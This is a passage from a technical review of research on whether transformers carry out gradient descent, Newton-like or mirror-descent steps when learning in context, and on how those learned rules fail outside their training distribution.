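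Reordering the examples would help to separate the two explanations. If a network applies a validation split, moving an example from the fitting part to the validation part can change which penalty is selected, so swapping particular examples should change the network's predictions in a specific way. Vladymyrov's updates sum over all examples, so their order makes no difference. However, a transformer that reads its examples in sequence may be sensitive to order for other reasons too.

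### Where the accounts disagree

Curvature correction and Newton's iteration are less opposed than the names suggest. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++, with suitable settings, reaches an error $\epsilon$ at condition number $\kappa$ in a number of layers proportional to

$$\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$$

GD++ converges at the same rate as Newton's iteration, so it is also a second-order method, and Fu and colleagues cannot distinguish the two by the speed they measured. They cite the proof as support for their own position.

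Both methods are fast because they compute high powers of $S$ in few steps. Each plain gradient step raises the highest power in the answer by one. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles it, and a linear attention layer that also corrects curvature can roughly triple it, because attention multiplies three token-dependent quantities.

The methods do leave different errors behind. After at least one exact Newton iteration, the remaining fraction of the error along every direction is a square, so it cannot be negative and the estimate never overshoots. After $L$ layers of GD++, the remaining fraction is

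$$(1-\alpha_1 c_1)(1-\alpha_2 c_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_L c_L)$$

where $\alpha_l$ is layer $l$'s learning rate and $c_l$ is the curvature that it meets. This is negative whenever an odd number of layers overshoot. To look for overshooting, one could build prompts with many different known curvatures and measure the error along each direction after every layer. The two-level data that Fu and colleagues used sample much less of this curve.

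Multiplying the inputs by 2 would test whether $\gamma$ is fixed. The curvatures in the earlier example would rise from 1 and 0.1 to 4 and 0.4, and a correction with $\gamma = 0.5$ would turn them into 4 and 0.26. Their ratio would grow from 10 to about 16, so the correction would now do harm. Newton's iteration as Fu and colleagues ran it chooses its starting point from the size of $S$ in each prompt and would be unaffected. (Their transformer construction uses a fixed constant there and would not have this protection.)

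Swapping activations between two prompts could test when the network uses the targets. Suppose prompts A and B have the same inputs but opposite targets, so that the correct answers for the same test input are 6 and −6. Halfway through the run on A, we would replace the activations of all its examples with those from B and leave the test token unchanged. Under GD++, every layer adds part of the answer. If three quarters of it were complete by then, the final prediction would be $4.5 - 1.5 = 3$. In Fu's construction, the first half of the network processes only the inputs, so the final prediction would be −6.

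The momentum account applies to a different task. Its velocity term disappears on noiseless data, which Fu and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues used for their main comparisons. The account is therefore mainly an alternative to Bai's selection mechanism, and noisy prompts are the data that could distinguish the two.

### The precision gap

All the iterative methods described here can reach almost any accuracy on noiseless, fully determined problems if they run for long enough. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained transformers can do the same, using networks of up to 64 layers on regression problems with 20 examples in five dimensions.

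With few layers, the transformers improved faster with depth than gradient descent does with steps, in line with Fu's results. But the deepest networks stalled at a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$, and going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. Gradient descent continued to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, almost a million times lower. Newton's iteration should also have passed $10^{-8}$ easily, because each step roughly squares the error. A mean squared error of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to an error of roughly $10^{-4}$, and one more step would reduce that to about $10^{-8}$, past what the arithmetic can resolve.

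Part of the problem is multiplication, which gradient descent and Newton's iteration both need. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on individual operations. Two-layer models learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with a squared error of about $10^{-8}$, but eight-layer models reached only $10^{-6}$ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also proved that a single layer of softmax attention cannot compute squares exactly for all inputs. Linear attention does not have this limit, so the proof does not affect the match that von Oswald and colleagues found in the weights of linear networks.

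Training also limits precision. Even architectures that can represent gradient descent precisely stalled at an error of about $10^{-5}$ with standard training, because each training batch gives a slightly different gradient. Liu and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging updates and by adjusting the learning rate according to how well the gradients of different batches agreed. Three-layer networks, including one with linear attention, then learned to perform a single gradient descent step, and repeating the step brought the squared error down to about $10^{-13}$. The team trained these networks on the steps themselves, so the result shows that such networks can implement the algorithm precisely, but not that training on predictions alone would lead them to do so.

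A stall at low error is therefore weak evidence against an iterative algorithm. Fu and colleagues had already seen progress slow in the last layers, and they suggest that training does little to reduce an error that is already tiny. The effect of changing the size of the targets is harder to explain this way. For noiseless regression, the predictions of gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's iteration are all proportional to the targets, so targets ten times as large should raise the squared error 100-fold, but in a 12-layer softmax transformer the error rose by a factor of $10^8$. This network resembles these algorithms only for targets of roughly the size used in training.

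## Optimisation inside transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence

In the regression experiments, researchers chose which elements of a prompt were inputs and which were targets, and trained the network to predict the targets. Language models learn to predict the next element at every position, and nothing marks an element as an input or a target. In their study of sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained this way still fits a model by gradient steps. They proposed a two-stage circuit in which early layers copy each element into the token that follows it, so each token holds an input and its target. Later layers then use gradient descent to reduce the squared error on these pairs.

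In the simplest task, each sequence follows $s_{t+1} = W s_t$ plus noise, where $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Each sequence has a new $W$, so the network must infer it from the elements seen so far.

### What the circuit stores and what it updates

Suppose that $W$ is a quarter turn and there is no noise. A sequence that starts with $(1,0)$ continues with $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the next element should be $(0,-1)$. After the copying stage, the token at position $t$ holds the current element $s_t$, the copied element $s_{t-1}$ and a slot for the prediction. The next layer uses the copied elements as keys, the current elements as values and the latest element as the query. With a starting model of zero and a learning rate of 1, position 3 combines two tokens:

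| Token | Key (copied element) | Value (current element) | Key times query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The layer adds $-1 \times (0,1) + 0 \times (-1,0) = (0,-1)$ to the prediction slot, which is correct. As in regression, the layer updates only the prediction and never writes out the fitted model, which here is

$$\Phi = s_2 s_1^\top + s_3 s_2^\top = W$$

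The element $s_3$ has two roles here, as the target of the second pair and as the test input.

A single layer takes this step at every position at once, but each position has its own loss, built from the pairs up to that point, and one learning rate does not suit them all. By position 5 there are four pairs, with two inputs on each axis, and the same layer would predict $(0,2)$ instead of $(0,1)$.

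Stacking several such layers does not produce ordinary gradient descent. Each token can draw only on earlier elements, so after one layer it holds a prediction from a model fitted to its own past, and the next layer would mix these different models. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore constructed a deeper network in which most layers improve the query. Let $S$ be the sum of $s s^\top$ over the inputs of all pairs so far. Each layer updates a vector $z$, which starts at $s_t$, by

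$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\big(s_t - (S + I/\lambda)\, z\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. With suitable step sizes, $z$ approaches $(S + I/\lambda)^{-1} s_t$. A final layer then takes one gradient step with $z$ as the query, and its prediction approaches that of ridge regression. The keys and values remain the original elements throughout, so no mixing occurs. A faster version also adds a multiple of the last change in $z$, much as momentum does.

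### How the evidence changes with depth and softmax

The evidence for copying is good even in full transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. The team trained seven-layer networks on sequences whose tokens each contained a single element. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's attention fell almost entirely on the current position and the one before it. A linear probe on that layer's output at position 50 recovered element 49 almost perfectly, but did much worse on older elements. When the team hid part of the system's state, the probe could recover elements as far back as 46. A least-squares method would also need more past observations in this case. For example, if the state consists of six numbers and each observation shows two, the method needs at least three consecutive observations.

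A characteristic mistake also supports the copying account. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, a format absent from training. Copying joins every pair of neighbours, so it would also treat $x_2$ as the target for $y_1$, adding $n-1$ false pairs to the $n$ real ones. The networks' error rose briefly before it fell, as did the error of least squares fitted to the same mixture of pairs. Predictions improved considerably when the team trained a separator token to go between the examples, without changing the networks' weights. This evidence is behavioural, but we would not expect such an error from a network just because it predicts well.

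The evidence for gradient descent weakens as the networks become more realistic. It is strongest for the single linear attention layer described earlier, whose weights almost exactly matched one gradient step. The layer's outputs also matched those of the gradient step perfectly once the team allowed for a learned starting model. Training sets both where the inner gradient descent starts and how far it moves.

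The evidence that a six-layer linear network learned an optimiser comes from probes and prediction error, not from a match in weights. Probes recovered both the next element and the ideal query $(S + I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$ more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts. In the construction, the prediction appears only in the last layer, so the trained network does something slightly different. The team concludes that it descends the loss and improves the conditioning at the same time. The network's error was also almost identical to that of six steps of the constructed method. This agreement is more convincing because the team tuned the method for its own best performance, not to imitate the network. However, a network that ran Newton's iteration could produce similar probe results, so the probes support some form of curvature correction without identifying which.

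In the seven-layer softmax network, the weights had a diagonal structure that only loosely resembles the construction. The team trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, then substituted it for that layer and measured the loss. When the elements had enough dimensions, they could replace any one layer after the first with little effect. Replacing the first did much more damage, which makes sense if that layer copies elements, because copying requires attention concentrated on a single position, which softmax can produce. The small effect of replacing later layers counts against the idea that they work like induction heads, which find a similar earlier element and copy what followed it, since that also requires sharp attention. But it shows only that the later layers are nearly linear on these data, and a linear attention layer can compute many things besides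 a gradient step.

The team also trained networks on sequences in which a small random neural network transforms each element before $W$ acts on it. The early feed-forward layers learned features from which a linear probe could recover the transformed elements. Later layers could then fit a linear model to those features. The network's error was close to that of seven steps of the constructed method applied to the true features. This is the weakest match, because the method was given the true features while the network had to learn its own, and the two could differ in both the features and the linear fit yet have similar total errors.

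### The mesa-layer

Instead of waiting for a deep network to approximate least squares, one can build the solution into a single layer. Von Oswald and colleagues call theirs the mesa-layer. It has the usual keys $k$, values $v$ and queries $q$, and its output is $\hat\Phi_t\, q_t$, with

$$\hat\Phi_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^\top + I/\lambda\Big)^{-1}$$

This is the ridge regression model that maps keys to values. If $\lambda$ is very small, the inverse is close to $\lambda I$ and the layer reduces to linear attention. If $\lambda$ is large, the layer predicts the quarter-turn sequence almost perfectly from position 3 onwards, including at position 5, where the fixed learning rate overshot. The layer updates the inverse at each position instead of recomputing it, so it has to process the sequence in order, which makes training slower than with ordinary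 attention.

A single mesa-layer did far better than a single linear attention layer on the linear task, and even six linear layers did not quite match it. A two-layer network, with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer, had the lowest error of all the models on the linear, partly hidden and nonlinear tasks. Deeper standard transformers came closer to this network's error than shallower ones.

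The team takes this as further support for their account, since an exact solver should help if standard layers are approximating one. But the solver should do well on these tasks whatever standard layers compute. For linear rules with Gaussian noise, least squares is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the nonlinear task reduces to a similar problem once a network has computed the right features. Any network that improves with depth will approach the error of a good estimator. Failure of the mesa-layer would have counted against the account, but its success is only weak evidence about the mechanism inside a standard layer. It does show that copying followed by a least-squares fit is enough to solve these tasks, provided the fit uses learned features when the rule is nonlinear.

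### When training leads to a gradient step

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* proves that, under fairly narrow conditions, training can reach the one-step construction. The network is one linear attention layer, and its tokens already contain the copied elements. The sequences follow $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ without noise, and $W$ is diagonal with complex entries of magnitude 1, so each coordinate only rotates in the complex plane. The weights start in the diagonal pattern of the construction.

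The remaining condition is that any product of coordinates of the sequence's first element averages zero if one coordinate appears in the product exactly once. Independent coordinates with mean zero, for example, meet this condition. The condition ensures that training never pushes the off-diagonal weights away from zero, so training only has to set two numbers, whose product determines the learning rate.

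The resulting gradient step can still predict badly. With long training sequences, the learning rate approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}$$

where $x$ is a coordinate of the first element. On a long test sequence, the layer predicts the correct value of that coordinate multiplied by the learning rate and by $x^2$. If $x$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the learning rate is $1/(5\sigma^2)$, so the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. A coordinate that starts at $\sigma$ gets a fifth of the correct value, and one that starts at $3\sigma$ gets nine fifths. The ideal rate would be $1/x^2$, which varies from one coordinate and sequence to the next, but the layer has only one rate. If every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, one rate suits them all and the layer recovers the rule. Simulations with five dimensions and 100 elements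 per sequence agreed with both predictions.

The paper also considers a case where the condition fails because every sequence starts with a vector of ones. It proves that training then does not end at a plain gradient step, unless the experimenter holds the off-diagonal weights at zero. The proof does not identify the end point, but in simulations the final matrices were dense with strong diagonals, which suggests preconditioned gradient descent. Whether training reaches plain gradient descent also seems to depend on the starting weights. When training began from random weights, the matrices became diagonal but with different learning rates for different coordinates, which is also a form of preconditioning.

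Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, extend the theory to noisy systems with a hidden state. The state follows a linear rule $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ plus noise, and the network receives one noisy number $y_t$ per step. For one causally masked linear attention layer, in which each position can use only earlier ones, they prove that weights implementing a gradient step on the model $y_{t+1} \approx w\,y_t$ globally minimise the training loss. The loss covers only the last prediction in each sequence, and the tokens again contain ready-made pairs. The theorem does not show that training finds these weights.

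Vladarean and colleagues assume that $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely, and this symmetry helps to explain the result. Replacing $A$ with $-A$ flips the sign of every second observation, which changes the sign of the products $y_t y_{t+1}$ but leaves the squares $y_t^2$ unchanged. So only the products can indicate whether the next observation will have the same sign as the last, and a gradient step from zero uses exactly their sum.

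The inner model has only one parameter $w$, so preconditioning could only rescale the step, and the theorem cannot distinguish plain from preconditioned gradient descent. A one-parameter model is also a crude description of a system with a hidden state. Models that use a longer window of past observations can be much more accurate, but no one has yet proved which weights are best for them. In experiments, the trained weights formed a regular pattern, which the team interprets as related to a generalisation of preconditioned conjugate gradients, a method that combines each new gradient with the previous search direction.

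Neighbouring elements of real sequences often resemble each other, which makes each one less informative. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed this effect in regression prompts rather than in next-element prediction. For a simplified linear attention model with many dimensions and weak correlations, they derived that $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only

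$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise relative to the signal. To obtain $k_2$, one adds up the squared correlations between an example and every example in the prompt, including itself, and averages over the examples. Suppose that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.82, which fades exponentially with distance, and that $\rho = 0.1$. A prompt of 100 examples then works about as well as 22 independent ones.

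The formula assumes that the test input is independent of the examples. When Letey and colleagues correlated the test input with the examples, errors fell much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Such correlation should be common in next-element prediction, where the test input is always the latest element of the sequence. It was mostly absent from the linear sequences that von Oswald and colleagues used, because drawing a new random $W$ each time leaves neighbouring elements uncorrelated on average. Their finding that softmax layers can act almost linearly may therefore not hold for more natural sequences.

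### Mirror descent on sequences of symbols

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied a simple process that generates discrete symbols, like those in text, rather than vectors of real numbers. To generate each symbol, the process picks one of the last $m$ positions, with probability $\lambda_g$ for the position $g$ steps back. It then draws the new symbol using a table $\pi$, which gives the probability of each symbol following the one at the chosen position. The table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it in its weights, but the network has to infer the probabilities $\lambda$ from the context because they change with every sequence.

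An ordinary gradient step could make some of these probabilities negative. Mirror descent, in the form used here, instead multiplies each by an exponential and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g\, e^{\eta\, \partial \ell/\partial \lambda_g}}{\sum_h \lambda_h\, e^{\eta\, \partial \ell/\partial \lambda_h}}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the sequence so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

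D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that takes exactly one such step from equal probabilities. In the first layer, each symbol's attention to an earlier position equals the probability that this position produced it. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence. The third multiplies the averages by a constant and applies a softmax to get its attention weights, which are the new $\lambda$. For example, with two positions, averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a constant of 4 give weights of 0.83 and 0.17. They also prove that, when the sequence holds little evidence and the learning rate is suitable, the step agrees to first order with the Bayesian estimate, which is the best possible; on long sequences the two diverge.

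Trained three-layer networks resembled the construction. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of one mirror descent step, and their attention maps had the same structure. In a version of the transformer simplified for interpretability, the first layer's attention matrix also approximated the table $\pi$. However, some of the training choices favoured the construction. For example, the networks trained only on the last symbol of each sequence so that they would need only one learning rate.

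The architecture may also explain why the rule looks like mirror descent. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, computes the same averages but would use 0.7 and 0.3 directly as its new probabilities. A softmax layer whose scores are proportional to the averages has to exponentiate them.

D'Angelo and Flammarion report that five-layer networks predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but they compare only performance. Some of these networks did better than two steps on long sequences, so they may use a different estimator.

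## In-context learning rules tested outside their training distribution

Most of the evidence that transformers run least squares or a gradient method in context comes from prompts like those they were trained on. Networks often fail on other kinds of prompt. Such a failure is evidence that a network isn't running a given algorithm only if that algorithm would have succeeded on the same prompt, so it matters how the new prompts differ from the training prompts.

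### What each algorithm predicts

The predictions below come from the algorithms' formulas, not from experiments on networks. Like those of gradient descent from zero weights, GD++ and Newton's iteration, the predictions of least squares are proportional to the targets. For a test input $x$, least squares predicts

$$\hat y = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ holds the targets. If we multiply every target by 10 and a network's predictions do not grow tenfold, it is therefore running none of these algorithms on the enlarged prompt.

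Larger inputs distinguish least squares from gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, because gradient descent may overshoot on them. A network that fails on such inputs could therefore still be running gradient descent.

New input directions can reveal a preconditioner that the network learned in training. If every training input lay along the first of two axes, the preconditioner's entry for the second axis had no effect on the training loss and could have any value. Suppose that entry is 0 and the entry for the first axis is 1. Given the examples $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to 3$, one preconditioned step on the summed loss predicts 2 for the input $(1,1)$, while least squares and a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 both predict 5.

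A learned preconditioner can also fail when the inputs merely change sign. Suppose that a network learns to fit lines $y = a + bx$ from inputs between 0 and 1, and then meets inputs between −1 and 0. The curvatures are the same as before, so plain gradient descent works equally well. For long prompts, the best preconditioner on the original range is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ -6 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

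On the reflected range, one step with this matrix turns the true line $y = 1$ into $y = 7 - 12x$, which predicts 13 at $x = -0.5$.

The true weights may also come from a region that training never covered. Least squares doesn't depend on which weights are likely. But if all the training weights lie in a limited region, a network can lower its error by learning which weights are likely (a prior). It will then do worse on weights outside that region, even if it fits the examples by least squares within that prior.

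Finally, the function relating $x$ to $y$ may change partway through a prompt. If the first half of the examples follows $y = x$ and the second half follows $y = 3x$, with the same inputs in both halves, least squares fits a slope of 2 regardless of order, and gradient descent on the summed loss converges to the same slope. A network that predicted with a slope near 3 after the change would be weighting recent examples more heavily, which neither algorithm does. A slope near 2 would be weak evidence for either algorithm, because many ways of averaging the examples would produce it.

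### Directions absent from training

In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested a transformer on input directions absent from its training data. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on noiseless linear regression in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt, but drew the training inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer predicted well on new prompts from this subspace and much worse on inputs from the other ten dimensions or from the full space. Least squares still worked on those inputs once it had enough examples.

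Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned least squares for the ten familiar directions and ignored the others. They gradually replaced the familiar part of the inputs with the unfamiliar part. The transformer's error rose steadily, but it did not match the error of least squares restricted to the familiar part. A preconditioner with zeros for the new directions therefore does not explain the failure, though one with arbitrary values might.

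The failure may also come from how the network encodes its inputs. Training gave it no useful signal about how to encode the ten missing directions, so a sound learning rule could have received poorly encoded inputs. One could test this by retraining only the input weights on the full space and freezing the rest. If performance recovered, the rest of the network would already contain a rule that works in all 20 dimensions.

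In another experiment, the training inputs covered all 20 dimensions, but the true weights stayed in a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer again failed when the weights came from the other ten dimensions. This time it had seen every input direction, but half of them had never affected the targets. When Hill and colleagues varied the size of the weight subspace between 5 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions, whereas least squares in the full space needs 20. The network had apparently learned which directions mattered, so it needed fewer examples but could not handle weights outside the subspace. This is evidence of a learned prior and is compatible with a least-squares fit inside the familiar subspace.

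Hill and colleagues also note that, on familiar prompts, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the model's once there were more examples than dimensions. This is weaker evidence against an approximate version of least squares, because Liu and colleagues found that standard training stalls at a small error even in architectures that can represent gradient descent precisely.

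The learned rule also closely reflects the input scale and noise in its training data. When Hill and colleagues rescaled the inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10, the error of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. Training on three scales substantially reduced the problem. This sensitivity to scale is evidence against least squares but not against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, which also depends on the input scale. The single linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied got worse on larger inputs in the same way as the corresponding gradient step. A transformer trained on noisy targets and tested on clean ones did about as well as ridge regression and worse than least squares.

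### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues then looked for a sign in the activations just before the readout that a prompt was unfamiliar. For each prompt, they computed the main directions in which these activations varied across input positions. On prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated and were nearly identical across prompts, but on prompts from the other ten dimensions, the main directions changed from prompt to prompt.

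They turned this pattern into a detector by measuring how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual ones. A range meant to contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts contained 94 per cent of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19 per cent of those from the other ten dimensions. For a transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent, so the detector's result depends on the network's training as well as the inputs.

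A closer match to the usual directions also correlated with lower loss. But this correlation pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both match and loss, so it could arise even if match and loss were unrelated within each group. The signature can help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it does not identify the step where the computation goes wrong.

### Larger coefficients

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025, revised 2026) ran a test that all the algorithms above should pass. For each degree from 1 to 6, they trained a separate 12-layer softmax transformer on noiseless polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. They then enlarged the range of the coefficients up to tenfold without changing the range of the inputs, which enlarges the targets by the same factor.

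On straight lines, the transformer's mean squared error rose about three million-fold, from $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to 27. A method whose predictions are proportional to the targets would show a 100-fold rise. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, which applies ridge regression to powers of the input, came close to this, with its error rising from 0.000022 to 0.0023. The transformers for the other degrees failed similarly to the first, with final errors between 29 and 38.

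For comparison, the last column of the table shows the calculated error of a method that fits every line exactly but never predicts a value beyond ±2, the largest target possible in training.

| Coefficient range | Transformer | Retrained without final normalisation | Polynomial kernel ridge | Exact fit, capped at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 | 0.000022 | 0 |
| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.000094 | 0.042 |
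| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.00021 | 0.46 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.00067 | 3.5 |
| ±7 | 10.36 | 12.18 | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.0023 | 26.0 |

The transformer's errors are close to those of the capped method, so much of the failure on straight lines may come from a cap on its predictions rather than a bad fit. But the match is only in average error, and for high degrees the cap would have to be well below the largest possible training target. A better test would group the predictions by the size of the correct answer. When the coefficients are large but the correct answer is within ±2, the capped method makes no error, whereas a network whose fitting procedure had broken down would.

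### Why removing the final normalisation does not help

Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two parts of the architecture. One is the normalisation layer just before the readout, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Before a learned scale and shift, the resulting vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ activations, or 16 when $d = 256$. A linear readout of a vector with limited length can only produce predictions within a fixed range.

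The final normalisation does not fully explain the failure, because a network that Naim and colleagues trained without it failed the test just as badly, as the table shows. They also multiplied all the targets in a prompt by a constant and found that predictions grew much more slowly than the targets, with or without the final normalisation. They conclude that the normalisation was not masking a rule whose predictions scale in proportion to the targets.

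The remaining normalisation layers could explain this. In this design, every attention and feed-forward layer also normalises the activations it reads, which limits how much it can add to a token. The test token starts with only the test input, and information about the targets can reach it only through these limited additions. As long as the test input stays between −1 and 1, the token's final activations therefore have a maximum size, however large the targets are. Removing the final normalisation removes this limit only when the test inputs themselves grow, because the network's skip connections can carry them directly to the readout.

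On this account, no network of this design could keep its predictions proportional to the targets at every scale, so the failure at tenfold coefficients reveals little about the procedure the network uses within its normal range. Removing all normalisation would not be enough to make the predictions proportional either. Naim and colleagues trained a simpler network, without normalisation or attention, that predicted from an average over encoded examples. Its error still rose from 0.00007 to 42, because training at one scale did not push the network towards proportional predictions.

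Another of their networks was designed to make predictions proportional to the targets. A transformer computed 16 features from the inputs alone, and a fixed ridge regression step then fitted the targets to those features. Its error rose from 0.0007 to 0.08, close to the expected 100-fold increase. The targets never passed through the transformer, so its normalisation layers could not limit them.

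Training on a wider range also helped, but it made the network less precise on the original range. With training inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, the error was 0.03 on coefficients up to 5 and 1.61 on coefficients up to 10. On the original range, the error was 0.01, over a thousand times that of the network trained only on that range.

### Attention that settles on a few examples

The other cause that Naim and colleagues propose is that attention concentrates on too few examples. Softmax attention turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If the highest of $n$ scores exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, its weight is at least

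$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

With 81 tokens, this minimum is 8 per cent for a gap of 2, 65 per cent for a gap of 5 and 97 per cent for a gap of 8. When Naim and colleagues drew test inputs from a range nine times as wide as the training range, the first layer's attention was, on average, as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 1.8 tokens, which is too few to fit a line reliably.

It is less clear that concentration causes the failure with larger coefficients. The team measured concentration with larger test inputs and left the examples unchanged. The failure remained when they flattened the attention of a trained network or trained new networks with flatter attention. A network with linear attention, which has no softmax, ended with an error of 29.7. Concentration may still matter for extreme test inputs, but these experiments give little reason to think it caused the results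 in the table.

Naim and colleagues also ran the reflection test described above. They trained a network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, and its accuracy fell sharply. Least squares and plain gradient descent would both have remained accurate, but a learned preconditioner would not. But the network was never trained on negative inputs, so, as in Hill's experiment, it may have failed to encode them correctly.

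### When varied training tasks are enough

In other experiments, transformers could generalise to weights outside their training range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear regression in ten dimensions, with 50 examples per prompt. All the true weight vectors had length 1, so they lay on a sphere. The training vectors came from a cap, the part of the sphere within a given angle of a fixed axis, so an angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

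Networks trained on narrow caps did well only within or near their cap. Those trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite end of the axis. With noisy targets, the threshold was about 135°. It hardly changed with the number of dimensions or layers, and similar transitions occurred in classification and in regression on small nonlinear networks.

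The gap in the training data for these results is fairly small, since a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere in ten dimensions. But it is real, because the training vectors reach only −0.5 along the axis while the test vectors reach almost −1. The area covered does not seem to determine the threshold, since the transition occurred at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere.

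Goddard and colleagues compared the networks with least squares on both sides of the threshold. Networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares within their cap when given only a few examples, because they had learned which weights to expect. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten examples. Training on wider caps thus weakened the learned prior and made the rule more general. This behavioural evidence does not show which algorithm the networks ran.

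Goddard and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) that a network needs enough different training tasks before it can learn new ones from the same distribution. Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the cap. With too few tasks, the networks could not learn new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they could learn new ones only inside that cap. They generalised to the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

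These findings are compatible with Hill's. Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill's networks failed because the test weights were orthogonal to all the training weights. Every cap, by contrast, contains weights that vary in all ten dimensions. This variation is not enough for generalisation, since networks trained on narrow caps also fail, but when the training weights lack some directions, a network can fit the training data without learning about them.

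Goddard's results also fit with Naim's, because the targets in Goddard's main test do not become larger. The inputs are Gaussian and every weight vector has length 1, so the targets have the same distribution wherever the vector lies on the sphere, and no ceiling on the predictions affects the results. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° also handled shorter weight vectors, which make the targets smaller, but Goddard and colleagues do not claim that the networks handle longer ones.

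### Writing out the steps

A network might generalise further if it could output its intermediate results. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a single linear attention layer that has to output the weight vector itself. Without intermediate steps, the best the layer can do is one gradient step, as when it has to predict a target.

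In the version with intermediate steps, the layer outputs an estimate of the weights, adds it to the prompt as a new token, and uses the longer prompt to produce the next estimate, so one layer can take many gradient steps. Huang and colleagues trained it on sequences of correct gradient descent steps. They prove that training converges to a layer that carries out these steps and recovers the true weights almost exactly. They also prove that the trained layer can generalise to prompts outside the training distribution.

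The learned rule implies some limits to this generalisation. The layer has no normalisation, and each new estimate depends linearly on the targets and the previous estimate, so if the first estimate is zero, its answers stay proportional to the targets. But its learning rate is fixed, and can be too large for larger inputs. Suppose the rate is 0.6 and the curvature in training is 1, so that each step leaves 40 per cent of the error. If the inputs double, the curvature becomes 4 and each step multiplies the error by −1.4, so the estimates diverge and get worse with more steps.

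The training sequences contained the steps of gradient descent, so the proof shows that the layer can learn this algorithm from demonstrations, but not that a network trained only to predict targets would learn it.

### The range of each claim

Naim and colleagues require a general learning rule to be accurate for every function in the class and every set of inputs that determines the function. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and number of steps also fails this demanding standard. A model that fails it is not an exact least-squares solver, but may still use an approximate method that works over a limited range.

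The claim that a single linear attention layer takes a gradient step holds well beyond the training data. The layer's weights match the algorithm, so the algorithm also predicts when the layer will fail. Deep softmax transformers have no such match, so claims about them need to state the range over which they hold. These transformers approximate least squares within the training distribution, and the Newton-like progress that Fu and colleagues measured from layer to layer is evidence of how they do so within that distribution. Training on varied tasks can extend the approximation to new weight vectors of familiar length. It does not extend to targets far larger than those in training, and Hill's results give no sign that it extends to input directions missing from training.

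Fu's layer-by-layer comparison could show what changes at the edge of this range if we applied it to Goddard's networks on either side of the 120° threshold, with test weights from outside the cap. A narrowly trained network might progress like Newton's iteration for several layers and then diverge from it, which would suggest a general procedure with a learned prior applied late. If the network instead differed from the first layer onwards, that would suggest a different procedure altogether.

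## Whether pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent

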